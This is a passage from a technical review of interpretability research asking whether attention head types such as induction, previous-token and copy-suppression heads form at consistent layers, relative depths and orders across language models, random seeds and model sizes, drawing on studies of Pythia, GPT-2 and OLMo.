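A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, but its layer is not, because a head can only read what earlier layers have written. Trott's positional axis asks whether heads of one type sit at matching positions in different models. "Matching" can mean three different things:

- Fixed layer: the type sits at the same layer number in every model.
- Fixed fraction: the type sits at the same relative depth, so a model with twice as many layers has it twice as far up.
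- Order: the type sits somewhere after the heads it depends on, and its position can otherwise vary.

Suppose a 12-layer model has an induction head in its sixth layer, and researchers want to find one in a 24-layer model. They should look in the sixth layer if the fixed-layer claim holds, and in the twelfth if the fixed-fraction claim holds. If only the order claim holds, they know only to look above the lowest previous-token head.

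Relative depth is a layer's position, counting from one, divided by the model's number of layers. Head labels count layers from zero, so L4H4 in Pythia 1B, which has 16 layers, is in the fifth layer, at a relative depth of 5/16 = 0.31. Using the layer number in the label would give 4/16 = 0.25. The two conventions differ by one layer, which is 0.08 of the depth of a 12-layer model and 0.02 of a 48-layer one.

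### Depths from published head lists

Xu lists three induction heads in Pythia 1B: L4H4, L7H0 and L7H1. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found L5H5 and L6H9, plus two "fuzzy" induction heads, L5H8 and L5H9, whose attention is weaker or more scattered. Another published list for GPT-2 small includes L5H5, L6H9 and L7H10.

The induction heads L4H4 in one model and L5H5 in the other are in nearly the same layer but at different fractions of their models' depth (0.31 and 0.50). L7H0, in the same model as L4H4, is two layers later than L5H5 but at the same fractional depth (0.50). A single pair of heads can therefore suggest that induction heads match by layer number or by relative depth, depending on the pair chosen, so the comparison needs the full list of induction heads from each model.

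The table shows relative depths calculated from published lists. The Pythia figures for copy suppression are for Dahiya and Blondin's heads, which may not all do copy suppression in the strict sense.

| Type | GPT-2 small (12 layers) | Pythia (12 to 24 layers) | OLMo 1B and OLMoE (16 layers each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | L2H2: 0.25; L4H11: 0.42 | Strongest head in 160M: 0.33; 410M: 0.25; 1B: 0.25 | Strongest head in OLMo 1B: 0.75; OLMoE: 0.56 |
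| Induction | L5H5: 0.50; L6H9: 0.58 | 160M: 0.50, 0.75; 410M (3 of 11 heads): 0.33, 0.38, 0.50; 1B: 0.31, 0.50, 0.50 | OLMo 1B: 0.19, 0.31, 0.81; OLMoE: 0.38, 0.50, 0.63, 0.81 |
| Function-vector | Slightly deeper than induction heads | Slightly deeper than induction heads | No data |
| Successor | L9H1: 0.83 | L12H0 in 1.4B: 0.54 | No data |
| Copy suppression | L10H7: 0.92 | 160M: 0.75; 410M: 0.54; 1B: 0.75 | No data |

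The fixed-layer claim does badly. Gemma-2-2B's strongest induction head is in layer 15, whereas OLMo 1B has one in layer 2.

Pythia provides some support for the claim that previous-token heads sit at a fixed fraction of network depth. The most selective ones are in layers 3, 5 and 3 of models with 12, 24 and 16 layers. A rule placing them a quarter of the way up would predict layers 2, 5 and 3, which is wrong by one layer in one model. A rule always placing them in layer 3 would be wrong by two layers in Pythia 410M. But this is only three models, and the quarter-depth rule does not extend to other families. The corresponding head is at a relative depth of 0.56 in OLMoE, 0.58 in the GPT-2 124M reproduction and 0.75 in OLMo 1B. Choosing the strongest head is also somewhat arbitrary when several are extremely selective, as in Pythia 1B.

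The average relative depth of induction heads can make models look more alike than they are. It is 0.44 in both Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, but no induction head in OLMo 1B is close to that depth. Two are in the first third of the model and one is near the top. Chance would also produce an average near the middle. If induction heads were equally likely to be in any layer of a 16-layer model except the first, their average relative depth would be 0.56.

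GPT-2 small and its reproduction, GPT-2 124M, are easier to compare because both have 12 layers of 12 heads. Xu found induction heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 124M, about two layers above L5H5 and L6H9 in GPT-2 small. This contradicts both the fixed-layer and fixed-fraction claims, which predict the same layers in models of equal depth. The reason for the gap is unclear because the models differ in training data and random seed, and the two studies selected heads differently. Changing the seed alone can move heads with the same function by several layers.

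The broadest evidence on position comes from *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, which studies 12 models with 6 to 48 layers. In general, the top 2% of heads by induction score sit in early-middle layers, and the top 2% by function-vector score sit slightly deeper. The paper plots these positions but gives no numbers for them in the text. The top 2% is also very few heads in the smallest models, such as one of 48 in Pythia 70M, compared with 24 of 1,200 in GPT-2 XL.

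The study speculates that function-vector heads may sit deeper because they compute something more abstract. Another possible reason is that heads change type during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector scores begin to rise at around step 16,000. Many eventual function-vector heads start with high induction scores, which then decline. If deeper induction heads are more likely to make this change, the remaining induction heads would be shallower on average. Comparing the depths of induction heads at step 1,000 and at the end of training would test this.

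There is much less evidence on successor heads. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) reports a successor score of 87.37 for L9H1 in GPT-2 small on the numerals from 1 to 97. It also finds that the MLP in the same layer does more than L9H1 to produce the next item, and that the head may only be boosting the answer or acting as a backup. L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B is 0.29 lower in relative depth, but this compares only one head from each model.

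Copy suppression also seems to happen later in GPT-2 small than in Pythia, though L10H7 and the Pythia heads met different selection criteria. The difference may arise because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found that attention's output shrinks relative to the MLPs' as depth increases, but rises again at the end of GPT-2 models. They speculate that the shared matrix causes this rise, but nobody has connected the rise to copy suppression.

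### Which heads must come first

Of the three claims, only the one about order has a mechanical explanation, which also explains why ordinary one-layer models have no induction heads.

In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues used path patching to look for heads that affect the induction heads' keys at the token after the first "John". They found two, L2H2 and L4H11, which attend mainly to the previous token and sit in earlier layers than the induction head L5H5. They found no significant effect when they ran the same test on the queries. This is evidence that the induction heads do not use pointer arithmetic on the IOI task, since that mechanism would act through the queries.

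Other types in GPT-2 small show the same kind of dependence:

- L9H1, the successor head, receives information from L4H4 and L7H11.
- L10H7, the copy-suppression head, responds on IOI to the name movers. Two of the three (L9H6 and L9H9) are in the layer below it. The third, L10H0, is in the same layer, so L10H7 cannot respond to it. L11H10, the other negative name mover, can.

Some previous-token heads come after some induction heads. In OLMo 1B, the most selective previous-token head, L11H10, comes after two of the three induction heads, L2H11 and L4H12. Those two must get their information from lower heads, such as L0H5 or L1H2. OLMoE's strongest previous-token head also comes after two of its four induction heads. Xu removed all the previous-token heads above the cut-off together, so the experiment does not show which of them feed which induction heads. Path patching in OLMo 1B could settle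 this, and might show that L11H10 has a different role.

The order claim is also weak. It rules out only the first layer for induction heads, which leaves 15 possible layers in a 16-layer model, so on its own it would save a researcher little time when searching for them in a new model.

### The four-stage hypothesis

If particular depths specialised in particular kinds of work, head types might sit at similar relative depths even when no strict dependence required it. Lad and colleagues propose that language models process text in four stages:

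1. Detokenization: early layers combine nearby tokens into words and names.
2. Feature engineering: layers up to about the middle build up information about the context, with little progress towards predicting the next token.
3. Prediction ensembling: after about the midpoint, many components jointly turn this information into candidate next tokens.
4. Residual sharpening: the last layers remove features that are no longer useful and adjust the final probabilities.

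The hypothesis started from two experiments on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. Lad and colleagues either deleted a layer, so that the residual stream passed unchanged to the next one, or swapped two adjacent layers. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic, and swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but not in GPT-2. Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them.

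For detokenization, they also measured the share of attention that heads give to the previous five tokens, which is highest in early layers and falls with depth. In Pythia 2.8B, they identified a head, L2H5, that attends from the last token of a word to the word's earlier tokens. Its relative depth is 3/32, or 0.09.

The evidence for the later stages comes from individual MLP neurons. Neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens appear around the midpoint of the network and are most common about 85% of the way through. Neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens are most common in the last few layers.

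The head lists for GPT-2 small fit this account fairly well. The previous-token heads that Wang and colleagues identified are in the first half of the network, the induction heads are near the middle, and the successor and copy-suppression heads are near the end. OLMo 1B, which Lad and colleagues did not test, fits less well because its sharpest previous-token head is three quarters of the way through the network. But the stages describe the average behaviour of whole layers, so a layer can contain one head that attends locally and still mostly do something else.

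Lad and colleagues call the evidence tentative. They say the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, several stages can happen at once, and particular kinds of token may follow a different course. The hypothesis therefore predicts roughly where a head type should be most common, not the layer of any particular head.

The swapping experiment is compatible with the order claim, because swapping adjacent layers only breaks dependencies between heads in those two layers. In GPT-2 small, swapping layers 4 and 5 would put L5H5 before L4H11, but L5H5 could still read from L2H2. The accuracy figures also average over ordinary text, where most tokens do not require induction, so the circuit could lose much of its function with little effect on the average.

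The panel also shows why layer numbers are a poor way to compare model families. GPT-2 runs attention and then the MLP in each layer, whereas Pythia runs both at once, so a head in the fifth layer can build on eight successive steps in GPT-2 but only four in Pythia.

### What the attention measure can show

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) points out that attention to the previous five tokens could fall with depth because later heads gather information from further back or because they spread their attention over more tokens. In either case, later layers could still move as much information between tokens as early ones. Attention sinks could also cause the fall. Xu found no first-token heads in the first two layers of any model tested, so sinks alone would make attention look more local in those layers than in later ones.

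Csordás and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B on maths word problems, skipped one layer for all tokens up to a chosen position, and measured how much the computation changed at later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect on later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. The second-half layers still mattered for predicting the current token.

This matters for head types because the output of a previous-token head that feeds an induction head is used at a later position. If other models behave like Llama 3.1 70B, such heads should sit in the first half of the network. Induction, successor and copy-suppression heads act on the current prediction, so they could sit in later layers. Most of the table fits this pattern, except for the strongest previous-token heads in OLMo 1B, OLMoE and GPT-2 124M, which may do something other than feed induction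 heads.

### Whether deeper models stretch the same computation

Csordás and colleagues also tested whether a deeper model computes new things or spreads the same computation over more layers. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the residual stream of Qwen2.5-14B from that of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The error was lowest between layers at the same relative depth. In a 20-layer and a 40-layer model, for example, layer 10 of the first would best predict layer 20 of the second. They conclude that the larger model more likely spreads the same computation over more layers, making smaller changes to the residual stream at each one.

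Stretching would favour the fixed-fraction claim, but the evidence for stretching is limited to one pair of models from one family. The residual stream also accumulates everything that earlier layers wrote, so any two models that move gradually from input to prediction might show a similar pattern, even if their heads were arranged differently. A single head occupies one layer and cannot be stretched, so a deeper model might spread its function over heads in several layers or put one head anywhere in the corresponding range. Stretching also cannot explain why Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B differ, because both have 16 layers.

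In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a reason that layers at certain depths resemble each other. They generated pairs of artificial languages from grammars that share their abstract rules but differ in the rules closest to the words. For a grammar with $L$ levels, the best possible predictor takes $2L-1$ steps, working up from the words to the abstract levels and then back down to the next word. If each layer does one step, a model's representations of a sentence and its translation should be most alike in the middle layers.

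Small transformers trained on these languages behaved roughly this way. With four levels the calculation takes seven steps, and models with more than seven layers showed the same rise and fall in similarity, stretched over the extra layers. The fixed-fraction claim would predict this stretching, but the evidence covers whole-layer representations rather than heads, and only in small models. The theory assigns one step to each layer, so it does not explain why a model with spare layers spreads the steps out.

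The same experiments suggest that relative depth can depend on training data. When the data contained few or no mixed-language sentences, models tended to learn a shortcut that combines all the downward steps into one, and similarity peaked near the end of the network rather than in the middle. Two models with the same number of layers can therefore reach the same point in a computation at different relative depths. If heads follow the same pattern, their relative depths should match only between models that have learned the same algorithm.

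## Whether retraining with another seed gives the same heads

Retraining a model with a different seed is about the mildest test of universality, because the architecture, data and training recipe stay the same. The seed sets the random starting weights and often the order of the training text. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found little or no difference between runs of a small in-context learning model when only the data order changed, which suggests that the starting weights matter more. Most of the larger studies do not separate the effects of starting weights and data order.

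### Why head numbers mean nothing across seeds

A head's number within its layer is arbitrary because the layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and the order of addition does not matter. Swapping all four matrices of L5H5 in GPT-2 small with those of L5H2 would not change the model's predictions, and neither would putting the layer's 12 heads in any of their roughly 479 million possible orders. Every head's initial weights are drawn at random from the same distribution, so training is no more likely to produce one order than another.

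Comparing weights directly is not a reliable way to tell whether two seeds produced the same head, because two heads can attend identically with weights that look unrelated. A head's queries and keys affect its attention only through their dot products. Multiplying $W_Q$ and $W_K$ by the same rotation therefore changes the entries of both matrices but not the attention pattern.

Attention patterns avoid both problems, because the entry $A_{ij}$ means the same thing in every model that splits the text into the same tokens. Researchers who compare seeds therefore run the models on the same text and look for heads that behave alike.

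### Best-match scores in 26 configurations

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, tested whether retraining with another seed gives the same heads, using 1,210 training runs. Twenty-four of their 26 configurations cover every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLPs, and Adam or AdamW as the optimizer. They trained each of these 50 times on 2 billion tokens from C4, a collection of web text. The other two are GPT-2 small with each optimizer, which they trained five times each on 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText.

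They compute a head's stability in four steps:

1. Take one trained model as the anchor, and run it and a retrained copy on the same prompt. Flatten each head's attention pattern into a list of numbers, and compute the cosine similarity between the anchor head's list and the list of each head in the same layer of the copy.
2. Average each of these similarities over 100 prompts.
3. Keep only the highest average, which belongs to the best-matching head in the copy.
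4. Repeat this for every other copy and average the results.

For head $i$ of anchor model $m$, with $N$ models and a set of prompts $P$, the stability is

$$S_i^{(m)} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\; \max_{j}\; \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \cos\!\big(A_i^{m}(p),\, A_j^{n}(p)\big)$$

A score of 1 means every copy has a head with essentially the same attention pattern, and a score of 0 would mean no head in any copy ever attends to the same tokens.

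In the 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, MLPs and the Adam optimizer, the average stability score was 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth, and rose again in the last layers. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was at a relative depth of 0.4 to 0.8, the range that also contains most of the known induction heads in GPT-2 small and Pythia.

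Bali and colleagues then searched every layer of the copy for each head's best match. Scores rose slightly because there were more candidates. Most heads still matched best with a head at the same depth, but the best matches for middle-layer heads were spread across neighbouring layers. So a head's layer carries over between seeds much better than its number within the layer does, though only approximately for middle layers.

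The smaller models may show the dip because they stopped training early. The 2-, 4- and 8-layer models saw only about 2 billion tokens, which is roughly when previous-token heads form in Pythia, so some middle-layer heads may not have settled. This cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 small had more than four times as much training and showed the dip too.

### What the score can miss

Attention sinks can make unrelated heads look alike. Suppose two heads each put 0.8 of their attention on the first token and the other 0.2 on a single token, but never on the same one. The cosine similarity between their patterns is

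$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.2^2} = 0.94$$

although the informative part of their attention does not overlap at all. With 0.9 on the first token, the similarity is 0.99.

Induction heads are especially prone to this problem. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) describes induction heads that act as sinks, putting over 90% of their attention on the first token, at positions where the text gives them nothing to match. Bali and colleagues used prompts of only 15 to 80 tokens, meant to be varied openings of stories, emails, recipes and so on, which give an induction head little to repeat. On such prompts, an induction head could match any sink in the copy, whether or not the copy has an induction head in that layer.

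Sinks probably do not explain the high scores in the first layer, since Xu found no first-token heads in the first two layers of any model. But other simple patterns, such as attending to the current token, would also produce high scores. Bali and colleagues also measured how much each head resembles the others in its own layer. Heads were most alike in early and late layers and most distinct in middle layers, so the most stable layers are also those where a match is easiest to find. A useful baseline would be each head's best match among the other heads in its own model. If its best match in the retrained model is no closer, the score does not show that this particular head recurs.

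The score also doesn't reflect how many heads of a type there are. Several anchor heads can match the same head in the copy, so if the anchor has two previous-token heads and the copy has one, both anchor heads could score close to 1. The score doesn't reflect the OV circuit either. On the IOI task, a comparison of attention patterns would rate L10H7 in GPT-2 small and the name movers as nearly equivalent, although they have opposite effects on the right answer.

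Stability fell sharply when Bali and colleagues lengthened their prompts from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens, but part of the drop comes from how stability is measured. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention pattern is the same in every head. If each token attends to a single token in both of two heads, and the heads match only on the first token's pattern, their cosine similarity is 0.2 on a 5-token prompt and 0.02 on a 50-token one.

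These flaws mostly raise the score. A score of 0.70 in the fifth layer is therefore good evidence that some heads there have no close counterpart in other seeds, at least in where they attend, but a score near 1 is much weaker evidence that a head of the same type has formed again.

### Weight decay

The AdamW models, unlike the Adam models, were trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Weight decay clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs and in all the attention-only models, but only a little in the 2- and 4-layer models with MLPs. The models predicted held-out text about equally well with or without weight decay, and the least stable layer was at roughly the same depth in both cases.

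Bali and colleagues tried weight decay because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. They report a negative correlation between query weight size and stability in 25 of the 26 configurations. Eight of the 26 have only two layers, so their correlations can only be 1 or −1. In the other 18, the correlation ranges from −0.03 to −0.96. Bali and colleagues' explanation is that weights which grow without restraint drift apart between seeds.

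Another explanation is that weight decay makes attention more uniform. Smaller query weights give smaller differences between match scores, so the softmax spreads attention more evenly. Two heads that spread their attention perfectly evenly have a cosine similarity of 1, even if they otherwise differ. This would produce both the correlation with query weights and the gain from AdamW without making any head's function more reproducible. It would also make heads in the same layer resemble each other more in an AdamW model than in an Adam model, which the other explanation does not predict.

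Developers of large language models usually train with weight decay, so the AdamW results are more relevant to those models. If the gain is real, the Adam results probably overstate how much heads vary between seeds.

### The residual stream and the importance of unstable heads

Bali and colleagues report that the residual stream is steadier across seeds than the heads that write to it. They measured this with centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, CKA builds a table of how similar the model's activations are for every pair of inputs, and subtracts averages so that each row and column sums to zero. If $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ are the tables for two models, then

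$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle \tilde K, \tilde L \rangle}{\lVert \tilde K \rVert \, \lVert \tilde L \rVert}$$

A high value means that the two models treat the same inputs as similar to each other.

CKA measures whether two models place the same inputs at similar distances from one another, while best-match cosine measures whether two heads attend to the same tokens, so a score of 0.9 does not mean the same degree of agreement on both. CKA can also be high for unrelated representations when there are few inputs and many dimensions, because the inputs then tend to be about equally far apart in each model. If each prompt counts as one input, the experiment compares 100 points in a space of at least 512 dimensions. Bali and colleagues mention only the opposite risk, that CKA can understate similarity. Applying CKA to the heads' outputs as well would give a fairer comparison.

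There is still good reason to expect the result, since two seeds could reach similar residual streams while dividing the computation differently among their heads. Such a difference between seeds would be evidence for attention superposition, or at least a reason to compare models by units larger than a single head.

They also tested whether unstable heads matter. They set each head's output to zero, measured how much worse the model predicted text, and correlated this with the head's stability within each layer. They describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy, with a trend towards unstable heads mattering more in deeper layers. A layer with eight heads gives only eight data points, so chance alone can easily produce a correlation of 0.5 or 0.6. They nevertheless present the trend as a finding in the abstract. The evidence for it is thin, but it would be worrying if it is real,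 because the heads that researchers most want to explain would be the ones least likely to recur.

### Previous-token heads in Pythia form at the same time but in different places

Best-match scores describe only finished models, whereas Trott followed previous-token heads through training, using nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). He ran each of the 36 models at 16 checkpoints on ten English stories of about 1,000 words. At each checkpoint he recorded the highest average attention from any head in the model to the previous token.

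This value rose abruptly around step 1,000 of 143,000, or after about 2 billion tokens, whatever the model's size or seed. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation across all 36 models. The trajectories of models with the same size but different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes. In larger models, the rise started slightly earlier and the peak was higher.

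The correlations show that previous-token attention jumps between the same checkpoints in different seeds, which fixes the time of the jump only to within roughly a factor of two. Eleven of the 16 checkpoints come at or before step 512, when there is still little previous-token attention, and the other five are mostly far apart. Any two models that start low and end high will correlate strongly, but not necessarily at 0.99. Two idealised models that jumped from zero to their maximum one checkpoint apart, at around step 1,000, would correlate at about 0.86.

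The position of the strongest previous-token head was much less regular. In Pythia 14M, which has six layers, it was in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Its position varied more in the larger models, with some tendency towards the middle layers. Trott tracked only the highest value in each model, so his timing results also do not show whether different seeds produce the same number of previous-token heads.

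In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) found the same pattern for heads that help the model work out which meaning of a word is intended. In "She liked the marinated lamb", such a head attends from "lamb" to the clue "marinated". They tested all nine seeds of Pythia 14M at 154 checkpoints. In every seed, this attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to the clue was in layer 3 (relative depth 0.50) in about half the seeds and in layer 4 (0.67) in the rest.

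This is probably not an independent confirmation, because the two studies may well be describing the same heads. The nine models are the ones Trott used, and in these sentences the clue always comes directly before the ambiguous word, so a previous-token head would attend to it anyway. Rivière and Trott checked for this in the main release of Pythia 14M. Some heads attended to the clue more than to previous tokens in general, but none did so reliably when words such as "kind of" separated the clue from the noun.

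### Six seeds that solve one task with different heads

Neither Pythia study removed heads in more than one seed, so neither shows whether different seeds depend on their heads in the same way. Xu provides a test by training a 51-million-parameter model with six different seeds. All six learned to retrieve a secret code from earlier in the prompt, and in each one Xu picked out the heads whose output became much more dependent on the text during that learning.

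| Seed | Heads identified |
|---|---|
| 42 | L0H3, L0H6, L0H14, L0H15 |
| 271 | L6H1, L6H10, L7H9, L7H15 |
| 149 | L6H2, L6H5, L6H6, L6H7, L7H13 |
| 256 | L5H10, L6H2, L6H4, L7H6, L7H13 |
| 123 | L5H5, L6H5, L6H11, L7H2, L7H4, L7H13 |
| 314 | L5H7, L5H14, L5H15, L7H0, L7H5 |

Xu notes that some seeds share heads, such as L7H13, which appears three times. This overlap is about what chance would produce. The last five of the six seeds draw all their heads from the 48 in layers 5 to 7, the last three of eight layers. If each seed picked at random from those 48, the ten pairs of seeds would share about 5.2 heads in total, and they actually share five. This slightly supports the view that head numbers mean nothing across seeds, though the layers are more consistent.

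The identification of heads is more certain for seed 42 than for some other seeds. Its four heads stood out clearly on Xu's measure, with changes of 20 or more. In seeds 271 and 149, the chosen heads had changes of only 9 to 11, while Xu reports changes of up to 14 among heads that were not chosen.

Xu then removed seed 42's heads from the seed 271 model, and vice versa. The table shows how often each model retrieved the right code.

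| Heads removed | Seed 42 (step 4,000) | Seed 271 (step 2,000) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 53% |
| Seed 42's heads, in the first layer | 15% | 25% |
| Seed 271's heads, in the last two layers | 84% | 27% |
| Random heads in the last two layers | 84% | 52% |
| Four other heads in the first layer | 85% | Not reported |

Seed 42 does not depend on the heads at the positions that seed 271 uses, since removing all 32 heads in its last two layers at the same checkpoint lowered its accuracy by less than two points. But removing the four first-layer heads hurt seed 271 as much as removing its own heads did. Xu concludes that the two seeds share these four heads and that seed 271 also came to use later ones. This conflicts with the caption of the paper's summary figure, which describes removing one seed's heads from another seed's model as having no effect.

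The two seeds are also unlikely to use the same four heads for the same function. A layer with 16 heads has 1,820 possible groups of four, and nothing would lead both seeds to put the function in the same group. A simpler possibility is that seed 271 is sensitive to losing any four first-layer heads, because all its later layers build on them. The table lacks the control that would distinguish these explanations.

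The two seeds also differed on a harder version of the task, with longer gaps and distracting text. Seed 271 reached 66% and seed 42 reached 33%. Xu links this difference to seed 271's broader circuit. But seed 42 scored 94% on the harder version at step 800 and 22% at step 4,000, though the same four heads did the retrieval at both steps. Accuracy on this test evidently changes a lot during training for reasons other than where the heads are.

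Despite these problems, the experiment is good evidence that the same function can appear in different parts of the network. The model trained with seed 42 does its retrieval in the first layer, and at least one model trained with another seed depends on heads in the last two layers. Both would have retrieval heads under a behavioural definition.

### Type, count, place and partners

The clearest evidence on how many heads of each type form comes from very small models. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only transformer four times on part of the Pile. The model has eight heads per layer and about 3 million parameters. In current-token heads, each token attends mostly to itself.

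| Seed | Current-token | Previous-token | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L0H5 | L0H1, L0H4 | L1H6, L1H7 |
| 2 | L0H6 | L0H1 | L1H0 |
| 3 | L0H2 | L0H4 | L1H6 |
| 4 | L0H6 | L0H0, L0H3 | L1H1, L1H3 |

Every seed produces all three types of head, as we would expect if head types are universal. But two seeds produce twice as many previous-token and induction heads as the others. Most of the remaining heads seem to memorise common sequences of tokens.

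In each seed, the number of previous-token heads equals the number of induction heads. The heads might form in pairs, with each induction head reading from its own previous-token head, but four seeds are too few to tell. If each count were independently one or two with equal probability, the counts would agree in all four seeds one time in 16. Path patching would show whether the pairs exist.

It is unclear why some seeds produce only one induction head. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* found that two weaker induction heads formed after the strongest one in its model, and suggests that they compensate for the strongest head's copying mistakes. If so, the number of heads would depend partly on how well the first one copies. A second head can also do a slightly different job. In seed 1 of the two-layer model, L1H6 matters more than L1H7 for patterns involving punctuation and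 special characters, which are common in code. A model with two induction heads may therefore have two narrower heads rather than twice as much induction.

Heads of the same type also developed similarly during training. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues estimated the complexity of each head's weights at successive points in training and grouped the heads of seed 1 by the shape of their complexity curves. The same grouping mostly classified the heads of the other three seeds correctly, though in seed 3 it did not separate the current-token head from the rest. This agrees with Trott's finding that the timing of heads recurs across seeds more reliably than their position.

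Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared four seeds of the same architecture without sorting heads into types. For a large sample of tokens, they measured how strongly each of the 16 heads supported or opposed the model's prediction, then mapped the tokens so that those with similar profiles sit together. The four maps look much alike, with induction patterns in the same region each time. Some of this similarity is expected, because in seed 1 a single direction accounts for 95% of the variation and mostly reflects whether the heads as a whole support or oppose a token. The finer details varied. All the maps have a cluster of spaces and line breaks at one edge, but it split off from the rest during training only in seeds 1 and 2.

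Retraining a two-layer model reveals little about whether heads form in the same layers each time, because the previous-token heads that feed induction heads can only be in the first layer and the induction heads in the second. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) studies a model with three layers of one head each, in which an induction circuit can use the first and second layers, the first and third, or the second and third. The starting weights determine which of these circuits, or which mixture of them, the model learns.

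Which circuit will form is hard to predict even when there are only three candidates. The circuit whose own weights start largest does not necessarily win, because two of the circuits share a component and so help each other grow, while the third competes with both by using the same layers differently. The same function appears from seed to seed, but the induction head's layer and the head it works with both depend on the starting weights. A 12-layer model has many more possibilities, with 66 pairs of layers and many heads in each layer.

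Even a type of head can fail to recur if it is specialised enough. *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019) trained two transformers that differed only in their seed to summarise articles. Both had similar numbers of heads that attend to neighbouring tokens, but only the first had a head that focuses on locations, which the study had found important to that model's summaries. One retraining is weak evidence, but it fits the other results. Heads that attend to neighbouring tokens or continue repeated sequences are useful for almost any text, and they have reappeared in every seed that researchers have checked by type.

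None of these experiments tests whether a model's successor or copy-suppression heads form again after retraining. Their largest models have 410 million parameters, and Xu's results for models with about a billion active parameters come from one training run per model. When two of Xu's models differ in the number of induction heads or the layers they appear in, the seed could account for some of the difference.

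## Whether a task is solved by the same heads as a model family grows

Retraining a model with a new seed is enough to move a function to different heads. Models of different sizes also have different numbers of layers and heads, so it makes little sense to ask whether they use the same individual heads. They could still use the same types of head, or solve the task in the same steps. Tigges and colleagues tested both possibilities in the Pythia family, mainly on the IOI task, and made the fullest case that circuits stay consistent as models grow.

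### The IOI circuit step by step

GPT-2 small solves IOI with a procedure a person could follow: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues tested the model on 100,000 sentences, and it preferred the right name in 99.3% of them. For "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the circuit has three steps:

1. *Detecting the repeat.* At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that includes its position. Induction heads, fed by previous-token heads, reach the same result by attending to the word after the first "John" ("and").
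2. *Steering.* At the final word, "to", four S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and read the signal. Their output enters the name movers' queries and reduces their attention to both mentions of "John".
3. *Copying.* The name movers, also at "to", put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary" and raise its logit.

Wang and colleagues checked that the name movers copy names in general by calculating what each would write if it attended only to a given name. A head's copy score is the percentage of the time that name is among the top five tokens. The name movers scored over 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

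Two circuits for this task can match in three senses. They can use the same individual heads for the same functions, a comparison that is only meaningful between checkpoints from a single training run. They can use the same types of heads, such as S-inhibition heads and name movers. They can also use the same algorithm, in which both detect the repeated name, steer attention away from it and copy the remaining name, regardless of which heads they use.

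Models can use the same algorithm with different head types, and heads of the same type can have opposite effects on the answer. In Pythia 160M, induction heads detect the repeated token without help from duplicate-token heads, which larger Pythia models also use. The copy-suppression head L10H7 works against the right answer in GPT-2 small, while its counterparts in Pythia support it.

### Following circuits through training

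Pythia's developers released 154 checkpoints of each model, 11 from the first 512 training steps and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, and the full run covers about 300 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues measured performance in models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and looked for circuits in those with up to 2.8 billion.

Two of the four tasks studied, IOI and greater-than (the war-dates task on which Xu tested Pythia 1B), depend heavily on attention heads. The other two, choosing a pronoun to match a name and choosing a verb to match its subject, depend mostly on MLPs.

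Because testing every connection at every checkpoint would have taken too long, Tigges and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much the answer would change if a connection carried activations from a corrupted prompt, such as one in which Mary gives the drink. They then searched for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when every other connection carried corrupted activations. Finally, they scored how strongly the heads in each circuit behaved like each head type.

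### When each type appears

In most of the models, induction heads appear soon after 2 billion training tokens, and successor heads appear at about the same time. Name movers appear between 2 and 8 billion tokens, while the models learn IOI or just before. Copy-suppression heads form over the same period, faster in some models than in others.

These times are close together for a run of 300 billion tokens, but 8 billion is still four times 2 billion. In Trott's study, previous-token attention rose more steeply and slightly earlier in larger models. However, larger models did not always learn faster. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned IOI fastest, while the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned it at about the same rate as Pythia 160M. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the speed at which heads form limits how fast a model learns the task, but they did not look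 for circuits in the two largest models.

Dahiya and Blondin checked this more directly for the heads that lower the repeated name, tracing L8H9 in Pythia 160M and L12H12 in Pythia 410M back through training. The share of L8H9's attention on the second "John" rose from 0.009 at step 2,000 to 0.85 at step 3,000. L12H12's share rose from 0.06 at its model's low point to 0.72 at step 3,000. Both heads were therefore active by about 6 billion tokens, within the range that Tigges and colleagues report.

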